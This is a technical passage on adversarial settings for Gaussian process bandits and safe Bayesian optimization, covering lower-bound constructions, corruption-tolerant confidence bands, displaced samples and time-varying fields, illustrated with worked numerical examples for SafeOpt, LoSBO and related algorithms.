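Cai and Scarlett (2021), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, work with a smooth bump that is exactly zero outside a small ball. Turned upside down, it is a pit in an otherwise harmless field. Under a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, a bump of height ε and width w has a norm of order ε/w^ν. Making it half as high halves the norm, but making it half as wide multiplies the norm by 2^ν. With a norm bound B, the narrowest possible pit of depth ε therefore has a width of about

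w ≈ (ε/B)^(1/ν),

measured in length scales and up to constants.

For ε = 0.5 and ν = 5/2, this gives 0.3 when B = 10 and 0.05 when B = 1,000. In one dimension, the norm of a specific pit is easy to calculate exactly. If the pit's depth at distance x from its centre is 0.5 · (1 − (x/w)²)³, the narrowest such pit with B = 10 is 0.33 wide at half its depth and 0.72 wide from edge to edge. With B = 1,000, these widths are 0.05 and 0.11, so the constants matter little here.

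If the domain is 10 length scales long in each direction, the number of places for a single pit is roughly:

| | B = 10 | B = 1,000 |
|--|--|--|
| Width of the pit | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Places in one dimension | 33 | 200 |
| Places in two dimensions | 1,100 | 40,000 |
| Places in five dimensions | 39 million | 320 billion |

The numbers for five dimensions are very rough, because a twofold error in the width changes them by a factor of 32.

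Pits cannot become nearly as narrow under the squared exponential kernel as under the Matérn kernel. A bump that is zero outside a ball has an infinite norm under the squared exponential kernel, so *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) uses a bump with faint ripples that extend over the whole domain. Its width shrinks only as 1/√(ln(B/ε)), ignoring constants. Raising B from 10 to 1,000 narrows a pit of depth 0.5 by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 6.3 for the Matérn kernel.

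### An opponent who respects the norm bound

According to *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025), when readings are noiseless, the posterior standard deviation at x equals the largest error that the posterior mean can make there for any function of norm 1. Multiplying it by B gives the depth of the deepest pit that such an opponent could have hidden from the existing samples.

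In the running example with a squared exponential kernel, a length scale of 1 and B = 2, suppose the agent has one exact reading of 1 at x = 0. The smoothest field through that reading has norm 1, so the opponent can add a pit with norm up to √(2² − 1²) ≈ 1.73. At x = 1, the posterior mean is 0.61 and the standard deviation is 0.80, so the opponent can lower the field to 0.61 − 1.73 · 0.80 ≈ −0.77. The closest place where the field could fall below 0 is x = 0.54. With a noisy reading, the valid band certified points only out to x = 0.14, well short of 0.54.

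This protection makes learning slow. If no sample has come near one of the places in the table, the field could have a pit there, so a valid certificate cannot cover that place. To certify the whole domain, the agent needs at least about one sample per place, which is feasible in one or two dimensions but means about 39 million samples in five. The agent needs these samples even if the opponent leaves the field perfectly flat, because it must still rule out every possible pit.

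### Hiding the best point

The same bumps, turned upright, limit how quickly any algorithm can find a good point. Scarlett and colleagues compare the problem to finding a needle in a haystack. The opponent divides the domain into M cells and hides a peak of height 2ε in one of them. Each point is within ε of the best value in at most one version of the field, so an agent must find the right cell to come that close.

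With a Matérn kernel, M is about (B/ε)^(d/ν), and the agent needs at least on the order of

(σ_n²/ε²) · (B/ε)^(d/ν)

samples. The first factor is how often it must sample a cell to distinguish a peak from noise, and the second is the number of cells. Halving ε multiplies this minimum by 7 in two dimensions and by 16 in five if ν = 5/2.

Cai and Scarlett give a simpler proof by comparing two fields. The first has a peak in cell A. The second is the same but has another peak, twice as high, in cell B. An agent that succeeds on both must sample cell B often enough to tell them apart, since samples from any other cell look the same in both fields. If the peaks have heights 0.5 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the agent must succeed with probability 99%, it must sample cell B at least 7.5 times on average. Since cell B could be any cell other than A, a field of 39 million cells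 would require about 290 million samples.

The opponent can also choose the height of the peak to maximize regret. The agent loses more on each sample that misses a higher peak, but a higher peak is also wider and easier to find. The opponent's best choice is the highest peak that the agent probably won't find in T samples. The agent then loses about ε on most samples, for a total regret of at least order T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)). With ν = 5/2, this is T^0.64 for two parameters, the rate given earlier for the best possible algorithm, and T^0.77 for six. With the squared exponential kernel, the peak could be in only about (ln(B/ε))^(d/2) cells, and the minimum regret is of order √(T (ln T)^(d/2)).

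Earlier lower bounds on regret covered only particular kernels. Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, proved that the regret is at least of order √(Tγ_T / ln T) for every continuous kernel that isn't constant, on any closed and bounded domain. They calculate which samples would be most informative under the kernel and build the hard fields from those, instead of placing bumps by hand. The peaks are so low that T samples reveal almost nothing about which field is the true one. The best known algorithms have a regret of √(Tγ_T) up to logarithmic factors, so the information gain γ_T almost completely determines how hard the problem is. The bound also applies to agents that choose their samples at random.

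### An opponent who ignores it

Suppose the agent assumes B = 10 under the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2. It has taken exact readings every 0.2 along a line, and all are 0.25 above the safety threshold. Halfway between two readings, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.008. A field with norm 10 could dip by at most 0.08 there, so the agent certifies the whole stretch as safe.

If the opponent can use a norm of 1,000, a pit 0.5 deep and 0.11 wide fits between two samples. The agent considers the pit's centre safe, but the field there is 0.25 below the threshold. The pit changes none of the readings, so the posterior mean and variance are the same as for a harmless field. No test of the model against the data can reveal the pit until the agent samples inside it.

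Re-estimating the kernel from the readings does not protect against an adversary, because readings that are all alike suggest a very smooth field, which lowers the model's uncertainty. *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (Bull, 2011) proves a related result for expected improvement, a popular rule for ordinary optimization, with noiseless readings. The rule finds the minimum of any function in the kernel's RKHS if the kernel is fixed, but may never find it if standard methods are used to estimate the kernel settings along the way.

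A correct Lipschitz constant L would protect the agent. The narrow pit needs a slope of at least 9 to fall by 0.5 within half its width, so an agent that uses a valid L can't overlook it. But an adversary who is free to exceed the norm bound may also be free to exceed L.

### Knowing where the agent will go

So far the opponent has relied on the agent missing a pit. To make the agent fall into one, the opponent has to know where the agent will sample. Maximum-variance sampling makes this easy, because the posterior variance doesn't depend on the readings. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) analyses the pure form of this rule, in which the agent uses the readings only at the end, to recommend the point with the highest posterior mean.

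On the interval from 0 to 3, with the squared exponential kernel from the running example and a first sample at 0, the rule next samples 3, 1.5, 0.7 and 2.3, whatever the field looks like. The last two are equally uncertain, so their order depends on how the program breaks ties. An opponent with the same kernel and noise setting can compute this list in advance. If the opponent puts a pit at x = 3, the agent hits it on its second sample. The opponent doesn't need to hide the pit, so it can be wide and shallow enough to satisfy any reasonable norm bound. The opponent can also put the best reward in the gap that the agent will visit last.

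GP-UCB and SafeOpt are harder to predict because their choices also depend on the readings. But both are deterministic, so an opponent who designs the field can simulate a run on it, and the real run will differ only because of noise. Predicting SafeOpt's route helps the opponent waste the agent's time, but it doesn't help them cause harm as long as the assumptions hold, because every point on the route is certified safe.

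### Walling the agent in

An adversary can stop a SafeOpt agent more effectively by surrounding the agent's seed with unsafe points. On a line, two unsafe points are enough, one on each side. In two dimensions, the agent could go around a single unsafe point, so the adversary needs a closed ring of them.

Lipschitz certificates from inside the ring cannot establish that any point outside it is safe, however precisely the agent knows the field inside, because every straight line from the inside to the outside crosses an unsafe point. The same limit applies to the unsafe gap on the line.

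A ring has a somewhat larger norm than a single pit. Under the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, a ring of width w, depth 0.5 and a radius of one length scale has a norm of roughly 1.25/w³. If the norm is bounded by B = 10, the ring can be as narrow as 0.5, compared with 0.3 for a single pit. The opponent can therefore surround the agent with a ring without violating any of the agent's assumptions.

On a grid, the opponent can stop the agent from expanding at all, even if every point is safe, by giving the seed too small a margin. With L = 1 and a spacing of 0.1, if the seed's value is 0.09 above the threshold, the agent cannot certify even the seed's nearest neighbour.

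SafeOpt's convergence theorem remains true in all these cases because it guarantees only that the agent will find the best point it can safely reach. The opponent decides which points those are. It could put a reward of any permitted size just outside the ring, and the agent would correctly report that it had found the best point inside.

### What randomization buys

An opponent can't be certain of catching an agent that picks its samples at random. If the opponent digs one pit in one of 39 million possible places, an agent that takes 1,000 samples uniformly at random has about a 0.003% chance of hitting it. But the opponent can dig more than one pit. In one dimension, under this Matérn kernel, the squared norms of pits that don't overlap add up. With B = 10, the opponent can dig eight pits in a domain of length 10, each 0.5 deep and about 0.5 wide at half depth. If the rest of the field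 is 0.25 above the threshold, about 40% of the domain is unsafe, and each random sample has that same chance of being unsafe.

Randomization is much more useful for limiting regret, especially when the opponent can choose a new field at every step. Suppose there are two distant points, and the opponent always assigns a reward of 0 to the one it predicts the agent will sample and 1 to the other. A deterministic agent gets no reward, although at least one of the points would have given an average of 0.5 or more. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin gets 0.5 on average.

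Exp3, the standard algorithm for this problem, keeps a weight for every point and samples points with probabilities that depend on those weights. It receives only one reward per step, so it divides that reward by the probability of sampling the point. If it samples a point with probability 0.1 and receives 0.5, it records an estimate of 5 for that point, and when it samples elsewhere it records 0. The estimate therefore averages 0.5, the point's actual reward. A point's weight grows exponentially with the total of its estimates.

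This correction becomes unstable when there are many points, because the probabilities are tiny and the estimates enormous. *Online learning with kernel losses* (Pacchiano, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2018) uses a kernel to share information between points, but its regret bound is loose for kernels like Matérn. For ν = 5/2, the bound grows as T^0.7 with two parameters, but with six it grows as T^1.1 and guarantees nothing. The bound also applies only when each of the opponent's fields is a single kernel bump.

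In May 2026, two groups independently closed the gap. Iwazaki (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Kernelized Bandits*, and Zhang, Scarlett and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret in Adversarial Kernel Bandits*, both allow any sequence of fields with norm at most B. Their algorithms limit the size of the estimates, which introduces bias, and add a bonus to compensate. The regret compared with the best fixed point is again about √(Tγ_T), or T^0.64 and T^0.77 in the two examples. So an opponent who changes the field at every step can cause hardly more regret than ordinary noise in a fixed field. Iwazaki's proof that no algorithm can do much better uses this similarity. At each step, the opponent adds a random multiple of a kernel bump to the same fixed field, which the agent experiences as noise.

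Zhang and colleagues require the opponent to choose all the fields in advance. Iwazaki lets the opponent react to the agent's earlier samples, but not to the current random draw.

Neither algorithm has a safety constraint, and Iwazaki's version shows why adding one would be hard. To keep its estimates stable, it draws a small share of its samples from a fixed list of points, computed by maximum-variance sampling before the first step. Over a run of T steps, the expected number of visits to each listed point is at least about one. If an opponent puts a permanent pit at one of these points, the agent will fall into it with a probability of at least about 63%. Three such pits raise this lower bound to 95%. If the field can change completely at every step, the agent also can't use earlier readings to certify that a point is safe, because a pit may have since appeared there.

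### Catastrophes and the need to overestimate risk

Exp3 can cope with catastrophes if the agent can test an action instead of using it. Suppose that at each step an opponent assigns each of K actions a reward between 0 and 1 and a risk of catastrophe. The opponent knows the agent's probabilities but not which action the agent will draw. After drawing an action, the agent either uses it and collects the payoff, or tests it, which reveals the reward and the risk but earns nothing. The payoff is the reward minus risk/τ, where τ is a tolerance that might be as small as 10⁻²⁰.

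Ordinary Exp3 is useless here because its regret grows with the range of possible payoffs, which is about 10²⁰. The agent instead caps the penalty for risk at a moderate number z in its calculations. To compensate, it tests a drawn action with probability at least risk/(zτ), and always tests it if this ratio is 1 or more, so it never uses an action whose risk is above zτ.

With z = T^(1/6) and a minimum testing probability of T^(−1/6), both the regret and the number of tests grow as T^(5/6), and neither depends on τ. For a million steps, that is about 100,000 tests, ignoring constants. With τ = 10⁻²⁰, the total probability of a catastrophe over the run is at most 10⁻¹³.

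These numbers depend on strong assumptions. The agent has to decide whether to test an action before it knows the risk, so it needs an estimate that is never too low. The estimates also can't be too high overall, or the agent will spend the whole run testing. At least one action must always be free of risk, and the tests must be harmless. If the opponent finds a single action that is certain to cause a catastrophe but has an estimated risk of zero, then in a run of a million steps the agent will test that action only 10% of the times it draws it, and use it without testing the other 90%.

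For a fixed field, the lower edge of a confidence band could provide the overestimate of how bad a point might be. But the band is valid only if the adversary keeps the field's norm within a bound B. Choosing actions at random limits how much reward the adversary can take away, though safety still depends on B.

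## Falsified observations and displaced samples

An opponent who can't choose the field may still be able to interfere with how the agent samples it. A malicious user can give false film ratings, a broken sensor can report nonsense, and a worn valve can deliver a different dose from the one the agent ordered. The literature gives the opponent one of three powers:

1. The opponent adds a falsification c_t to each reading, so that y_t = f(x_t) + noise + c_t. The sizes |c_t| may add up to at most a corruption budget C over the whole run.
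2. The opponent falsifies only a few readings but may change each of them by any amount.
3. The opponent leaves the readings alone but moves the sample, so that the agent chooses x and actually tests a point up to a distance ε away.

In all three cases, the field itself stays fixed, and the opponent usually knows both the field and the algorithm.

### Making the data fit another field

Suppose the field has a peak of height 1 and another of height 0.7 far away. The opponent wants the agent to settle on the lower one. Whenever the agent samples near the higher peak, the opponent subtracts the value of a smooth bump function, at most 0.5, from the reading. The data then look like noisy readings of a different field, f̃, whose best point is the lower peak.

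Han and Scarlett proved when such an attack works. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. Every point whose value under f̃ is within Δ of the best lies in the region where the opponent wants the agent to go, and f̃ equals f at those points.
2. The two fields differ by at most B_0 anywhere.
3. The false field has norm at most B, so the agent considers it possible.

Suppose also that, without an opponent, the algorithm takes at most N_0 samples that are more than Δ below the maximum, with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, with the same probability, the opponent makes the algorithm take all but at most N_0 of its samples in the target region, and changes the observations by at most B_0 · N_0 in total.

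The proof relies on the algorithm's own guarantee, which applies to f̃ because f̃ is an admissible field. At most N_0 samples can therefore be poor under f̃. All other samples land in the target region, where the two fields agree and the opponent has nothing to falsify. Each poor sample uses at most B_0 of the opponent's budget. If B_0 = 0.5 and N_0 = 200, a budget of 100 is enough to put at least 98% of 10,000 samples in the target region.

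The faster an algorithm learns, the fewer poor samples it takes and the smaller the budget the opponent needs. Elimination with a smooth enough kernel takes a number of poor samples that doesn't depend on the length of the run, so a fixed budget can mislead it indefinitely and may even make it discard the true best point permanently. Against GP-UCB, the required budget grows slowly with the number of samples. The third condition also means that no check of the model against the data can detect the attack, because the falsified data have exactly the distribution that a real field would produce.

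These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and nobody knows the smallest sufficient budget. An attack is hardest when the field keeps rising beyond the target region. Any smooth falsification then either leaves the apparent best point outside the region or has to alter readings at the apparent best points, which uses some of the opponent's budget on every visit.

### What the attacks cost in practice

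Han and Scarlett tested several attacks on GP-UCB, on nine standard test problems with up to six parameters and on two simulated tasks in which a robot pushes an object. The runs lasted 100 or 250 steps. They measured each attack by the sum of its falsifications divided by the field's range, so a total of 1 is enough to make the best point look like the worst one once. On most problems, at least one attack drew most samples into the target region with a total of about 1 or less.

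Clipping was the most reliable attack. It caps all readings outside the target region slightly below the best value inside it, which requires knowing the field. A simpler attack subtracts the same amount from every reading outside the region and requires no knowledge of the field. Subtraction usually had to alter the readings more in total, but it worked best on a bowl-shaped field with a single maximum. Clipping flattened much of that field, so GP-UCB spent a long time exploring it while the attacker kept altering readings. Subtraction preserved the slopes, which made the area easy for GP-UCB to rule out.

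Weak attacks could require a lot of corruption in total and still fail. If the capped area looked exactly as good as the target region, the agent kept returning to it, and the opponent had to falsify the observation each time. As the theorem suggests, attacks were easiest against the squared exponential kernel, with which an agent learns fastest, harder against a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, and hardest against one with ν = 3/2.

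### Widening the band for a limited total

Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, gave the agent a band that allows for the falsifications. The posterior mean at x is a weighted sum of the readings, Σ w_i y_i, so falsifications shift it by Σ w_i c_i. The posterior variance at x is at least λ Σ w_i², where λ is the model's noise variance. No single weight can therefore be larger than σ_t(x)/√λ, and the total shift is at most

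C σ_t(x)/√λ.

Adding C/√λ to β_t makes the confidence band valid again at all points and times, with probability at least 1 − δ. Falsified readings shift the posterior mean less where the posterior variance is small, because the mean there depends on many readings.

In the illustration, the opponent had a budget of 3.5 and lowered the readings around the best point by a third of that point's value. Ordinary GP-UCB stopped sampling this area early and then sampled around a lower peak. With the wider band, it kept the area as a candidate until the opponent's budget ran out, and then found the true maximum.

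GP-UCB with this band has regret of at most order C√(γ_T T) plus the usual bound without falsifications. Cai and Scarlett proved that, with a Matérn kernel, any deterministic algorithm can have regret of at least order C^(ν/(d+ν)) T^(d/(d+ν)), even if the readings contain no noise. For ν = 5/2 and two parameters, this is C^0.56 T^0.44, compared with C · T^0.64 in the upper bound.

A rough calculation reproduces this limit. The opponent hides a peak of height ε in one of many cells and cancels it whenever the agent samples there. A budget of C lasts for C/ε visits, so the agent has to visit every cell about that many times before it can rule the peak out. Against a deterministic agent, the opponent needs little of its budget because it knows where the next sample will be and uses the budget only when that sample falls on the peak.

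Randomization makes it harder for the opponent to mislead the agent. Bogunovic and colleagues let the opponent know the agent's probabilities but not its actual draw, and they count the largest falsification prepared at each step against the opponent's budget, whether or not the agent samples there. Their second algorithm, Fast-Slow GP-UCB, runs two copies of GP-UCB. The slow copy has a wide band and acts with probability 1/C, and the fast copy acts the rest of the time. Since the opponent can't tell which copy will receive a reading, the slow copy gets on average only 1/C of the total falsification C, or 1. The algorithm is meant to learn quickly if there is no opponent, whereas using a wide band alone reduces the agent's reward even then.

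Han and Scarlett considered Fast-Slow GP-UCB a theoretical device and tested wider confidence bands instead. With these, attacks took slightly more effort and were slightly less successful. But their test used a weak version of the defence. They added a constant of at most 8 under a square root, which raised the scaling factor at step 100 only from 1.6 to 3.3. Having the algorithm assume noisier readings helped more, particularly against attacks that altered only small areas.

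In *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (2022), Bogunovic, Li, Krause and Scarlett developed an elimination algorithm for the same problem. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025) point out that its regret bound also grows with C. They object to the budget itself, because a single large enough error, such as a contaminated laboratory sample, can exceed any C the user planned for.

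### A few false readings of any size

Ezzerg and colleagues limit the number of false readings, k, instead of their size. Their model trusts a reading fully if it lies within a distance a of a predicted value. Beyond that, it multiplies the reading's assumed noise variance by

1 + ((distance − a)/s)²,

where s is a scale that the user chooses. In the simplest version the predicted value is always zero, and a is the largest value that the field could have plus a limit on the noise.

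In the running example, the field lies between −2 and 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a = 2.3 is reasonable. Let s = 1, and suppose that the only reading, at x = 0, is false:

| False reading | Ordinary posterior mean at x = 0 | Robust posterior mean at x = 0 |
|--|--|--|
| 2.3 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 9.90 | 6.24 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.10 |

An enormous error has almost no effect, but a moderate one can still do considerable damage, and one within the plausible range counts in full. The algorithm therefore also widens its band by a term that grows with √k. It then multiplies the band by another factor, because the agent doesn't know which readings are false and can't calculate the uncertainty that the honest ones alone would leave. With a prior variance of 1, this factor is

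Ψ(k) = √(1 + q(1 + q)), where q = k/σ_n².

The regret is at most of order Ψ(k)(1 + √k) β_T √(T(γ_T + k)), up to logarithmic factors. Without false readings, this bound is the same as for GP-UCB. With a squared exponential kernel, the bound grows more slowly than T as long as k grows more slowly than T^(1/4). A second version uses a robust estimate of the field as its predicted value, and its proof holds only for up to about T^(1/7) false readings. For 10,000 samples, these limits are roughly 10 and 4 false readings, ignoring constants.

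Ezzerg and colleagues believe their proofs are too pessimistic. Their experiments used around T^(1/3) false readings. In one test with 100 samples, an opponent who knew the best point reported low values near it and high values far away. GP-UCB had the highest regret, and the second version kept its regret low. With no false readings, both versions did as well as GP-UCB. An older heuristic that discards outliers also did well but has no regret bound. The theory requires the user to know k, but in the experiments the algorithms estimated it by counting the readings outside the trusted range.

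Ignoring outliers has a drawback for safety. In another experiment, the agent tuned the training of an image classifier, and the opponent made some runs crash, which the experimenters recorded as a score of −2. The robust methods did well because they largely ignored the crashes. A safe explorer that ignored a real crash would discard its most important reading. A correct limit on the field's values keeps genuine readings inside the trusted range, but in these experiments Ezzerg and colleagues used a fixed limit of 1 even for fields with larger values.

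### When the sample lands somewhere else

If an opponent can move the sample, a high, narrow peak may be a worse choice than a lower, broader one. StableOpt, which Bogunovic, Scarlett, Jegelka and Cevher introduced in 2018, looks for the point with the best worst case,

max over x of min over |δ| ≤ ξ of f(x + δ),

where the user supplies the radius ξ. It applies the optimism of GP-UCB to this worst-case value. In its original setting, the agent samples exactly where it wants during the search, and the opponent moves only the final recommendation.

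For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and two parameters, the bounds that Cai and Scarlett list imply that halving the permitted error multiplies the required number of samples by a factor of 7 to about 25. The lower figure is the same as for ordinary optimization.

The radius is hard to choose. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2025), in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, replace it with a reward τ that the user considers good enough. In their setting, the opponent moves every sample by an unknown distance, and the agent sees where each one landed. Their two algorithms judge points differently:

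- AdveRS-2 looks for the point with the largest critical radius, the distance by which the opponent can move the sample without pushing the reward below τ.
- AdveRS-1 looks for the point with the lowest fragility, the smallest number κ for which the reward never falls below τ − κ · (distance moved).

Consider a narrow peak that has the value 1 − 5r at a distance r from its centre and a broad one, far away, with the value 0.7 − 0.5r. Both fall to zero and stay there. With τ = 0.6, their centres compare as follows:

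| | Narrow peak | Broad peak |
|--|--|--|
| Reward if the sample stays in place | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Worst reward within 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Worst reward within 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Critical radius | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Fragility | 3.0 | 0.43 |

StableOpt would choose the narrow peak with ξ = 0.05 and the broad one with ξ = 0.2. If the user assumes ξ = 0.05 but the opponent can move samples by 0.2, the agent may get no reward. AdveRS-1 and AdveRS-2 both choose the broad peak without knowing what the opponent can do.

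Since the field is unknown, both algorithms compute these quantities from the upper edge of the confidence band. Saday and colleagues measure regret only as the shortfall below τ. For AdveRS-2, the total shortfall is at most 4β_T √(Tγ_T) if the opponent never moves a sample farther than the largest critical radius of any point. AdveRS-1 doesn't need this condition, but its bound adds B times the total distance the opponent moves the samples. In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid such a term. The bounds measure the distance between two points by how much their kernel functions differ, while the experiments used ordinary distance.

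In a simulation where the condition held, StableOpt's regret grew linearly with the number of samples when its assumed radius was four times or half the true value. AdveRS-2 consistently reached the target. When the opponent could move samples three times as far, no algorithm reached the target.

*Robust Entropy Search for Safe Efficient Bayesian Optimization* (Weichert, Kister and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related problem, in which engineers can control conditions such as temperature and humidity in the laboratory but not when the product is in use. Its algorithm chooses the samples expected to reveal most about which design has the best worst-case performance. "Safe" in the title refers to the finished design's performance, and the algorithm places no safety limit on the samples taken during the search.

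### What a false reading does to the safe set

None of these robust methods restricts its samples to points it has certified as safe. A safe explorer does, but if it receives data from a false field f̃, it guarantees only that f̃ is above the threshold at the points it chooses. An opponent usually lowers readings to mislead the explorer about reward but has to raise them to cause harm, and one unsafe sample may be enough.

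If the lower end of the band at x is l, a Lipschitz rule certifies all points within a distance (l − h)/L of x. If the opponent raises l by c, this distance grows by c/L. With c = 0.5 and L = 2, the certified set extends 0.25 farther than the unaltered data justify.

For the field on a line with L = 1 and an unsafe stretch from 0.8 to 1.2, the same c adds 0.5 to the lower end. With unfalsified observations, the lower end at x = 0.7 was 0.05, which certified points out to 0.75. Raising it to 0.55 would certify everything out to 1.25, including the whole unsafe stretch.

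Not every false certificate leads to harm, because the band or the noise limit usually leaves some slack. LoSBO certifies points from single readings using only L and a noise limit E. In the running example, it subtracts E = 0.3 from each reading. If the noise in a reading is zero, this subtraction offsets the first 0.3 of a falsification of 0.5, but the remaining 0.2 still extends the set by 0.1 beyond what the true value justifies.

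SafeOpt also has trouble recovering from a false reading. Suppose the true value at x = 0 is 0.4, L = 2, h = 0, and the agent uses β = 2, as is common. A false reading of 0.9 gives a lower end of 0.69 and certifies points out to 0.35, although the true value justifies only 0.20. After another 99 readings of 0.4, the current band would certify points only out to 0.19. In the original SafeOpt, however, the lower end never drops, so it stays at 0.69 and the points out to 0.35 remain certified. By then the upper end is about 0.42, below the lower end, but the algorithm doesn't check for this contradiction. The practical version by Berkenkamp and colleagues uses only the current band, so it can withdraw a certificate, but the agent may already have relied on it.

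Falsely low readings don't cause unsafe samples, but they can stop exploration. In the original SafeOpt, they permanently lower the upper confidence bound, so the agent may stop considering the best point or a point that would have expanded the safe set.

### Which limits on the opponent keep the agent safe

Falsifications are easiest to handle when each has a known limit c̄. Noise and falsification together can then change a reading by at most E + c̄, so LoSBO stays safe with certainty if it uses E + c̄ as its noise limit. With E = 0.3, c̄ = 0.5 and L = 2, a reading of 1 lets LoSBO certify points within 0.10 of the sampled point, instead of 0.35. If c̄ is 0.7 or more, LoSBO can certify nothing beyond the sampled point from that reading.

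When an opponent can falsify readings, SafeOpt has to widen the band at x by c̄ Σ|w_i|, where the w_i are the readings' weights in the posterior mean. Assuming a larger noise scale R is not enough, because the theory requires noise that averages to zero, and an opponent can push every reading in the same direction. With many readings at a single point, the weights add up to almost 1, so the band there never becomes much narrower than ±c̄.

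A limit C on only the total change gives less protection, because the opponent can apply all of it to one reading, so LoSBO has to subtract E + C. Suppose an opponent can change each of 100 readings by up to 0.05. If the user knows this limit per reading, LoSBO can subtract 0.35, and a reading of 1 certifies points up to 0.33 away. If the user knows only the total, C = 5, LoSBO has to subtract 5.3, and the same reading certifies nothing.

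Averaging helps because a budget of 5 can shift the mean of 100 readings by at most 0.05. The widened band from Bogunovic and colleagues uses this. SafeOpt's safety proof needs only a band that contains the field at all points and times, and theirs does so with probability at least 1 − δ, although their theorems are about regret. Replacing β_t with β_t + C/√λ therefore keeps SafeOpt safe against an opponent with budget C.

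This protection requires more samples. In the running example, one uncorrupted reading of 1 at x = 0 gives a lower edge of 0.42. With λ = 0.01 and C = 0.5, the scaling factor rises from 5.7 to 10.7, and the agent needs four such readings to reach the same lower edge. With C = 5, it needs about a hundred. The user also has to know C, and the agent can't check either C or B in advance.

If the opponent can change a reading by any amount, no certificate that depends on a single reading is valid. LoSBO could instead require k + 1 separate readings that each certify the same point, where k is the largest possible number of false readings. At least one of them must be genuine, so the point is safe. This multiplies the number of readings needed for each certificate by at least k + 1.

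The band from Ezzerg and colleagues should also be valid for this purpose, but it is far too wide. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a single possible false reading, the factor Ψ is about 100. This raises the half-width at x = 0 from 0.57 to at least 57, although the field only ranges from −2 to 2.

Displaced samples reduce the margin in a similar way. If the opponent can move a sample by ε, every point within ε of the chosen one must be safe, so the reach of a Lipschitz certificate shrinks by ε. With ε = 0.1, the reach in the running example falls from 0.21 to 0.11. If the agent also doesn't see where its samples land, each reading may be off by another Lε = 0.2, and the reach falls to 0.01. The seed needs the same protection, since the opponent can also move the first sample.

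### Contexts chosen by an opponent

An opponent may also control the context, such as the wind or the flying speed. Each context has its own safe set, so an agent that knows many safe controllers for calm weather may know none for a storm. An opponent who controls the weather can start a storm at any time, and the agent may then have no certified controller to choose, whatever selection rule it uses.

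Berkenkamp and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the safe set is non-empty for every context that comes up. The user can meet this requirement by supplying a safe seed for every context in advance, or by letting the algorithm stop and ask an expert whenever the safe set is empty. The second option requires the expert to know a safe action in whatever situation the opponent creates.

Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ, every sample is safe whatever order of contexts the opponent chooses. But the order affects how fast the agent learns. The theorem guarantees a nearly optimal choice in a context only after the agent has encountered that context often enough, and an opponent can withhold it. Time spent in other contexts also raises β_t, since a single band has to cover all of them, so the proof requires more visits. In practice, data from similar contexts often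 speed up learning.

The assumption also requires the agent to know the context before it acts. Saday and colleagues tested a case where it doesn't, using an FDA-approved simulator of type 1 diabetes. The agent chose an insulin dose based on a meal's announced carbohydrate content, but the actual content differed by a random amount, typically about the carbohydrate in two slices of bread. Every algorithm's regret grew steadily. StableOpt did best when it was given the typical size of the error, but both AdveRS algorithms did better than StableOpt when it was given the wrong size. To guarantee safety, the agent would need a dose certified as safe for every carbohydrate content the meal might actually have, and there may be no such dose.

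## Safe sets in fields that change over time

Most guarantees so far assume that the field stays the same while the agent explores it. In practice, a drone's battery drains, the wind picks up, and shadows move across the ground where a solar-powered rover is driving. These changes are exogenous, meaning they happen whatever the agent does. They can make a point unsafe long after the agent has correctly certified it as safe.

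The original SafeOpt never lowers a bound or withdraws a certificate, which is sound only if the field doesn't change. Suppose that, in the running example with L = 2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the value at x = 0 starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 before every sample, and the agent samples only there. After 100 samples, the value has reached the threshold of 0. Leaving noise aside, the posterior mean is still 0.49, because old readings count as much as new ones, and the band that should contain the true value runs from 0.43 to 0.56. SafeOpt still uses its highest lower bound, 0.76, from around the fifteenth sample, so it certifies every point out to 0.38, although x = 0 itself is about to become unsafe.

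The practical version by Berkenkamp and colleagues can withdraw certificates, but that doesn't help much here, because the current band is wrong too.

### Giving old readings less weight

The usual repair is to include time in the kernel. Mandl and Kekkonen (2026), in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*, analyse a model that Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher proposed in 2016. At each step, the field is a mixture of the previous field and a fresh random one:

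f_{t+1}(x) = √(1 − ε) f_t(x) + √ε g_{t+1}(x).

Here g_{t+1} is a new draw from the Gaussian process, and ε is the drift rate, between 0 and 1. The covariance between the value at x at time t and the value at x′ at time t′ is then

k(x, x′) · (1 − ε)^(|t − t′|/2).

The posterior formulas stay the same, with this kernel in place of the old one. For a single reading y at x = 0 and a prior variance of 1, the posterior a steps later is

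mean = k(x, 0) · (1 − ε)^(a/2) · y / (1 + σ_n²)

variance = 1 − k(x, 0)² · (1 − ε)^a / (1 + σ_n²).

As the reading ages, the mean returns to the prior mean and the variance grows back towards 1. With ε = 0.01, a reading of 1 and β = 2, the certificate shrinks like this:

| Age of the reading | Mean at x = 0 | Standard deviation at x = 0 | Certified out to |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
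| 5 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 0.63 | nothing |

After 22 steps, even the sampled point is no longer certified as safe. With β = 5.7, which is valid if the norm bound B = 2 covers variation over time as well as space, this happens after two steps.

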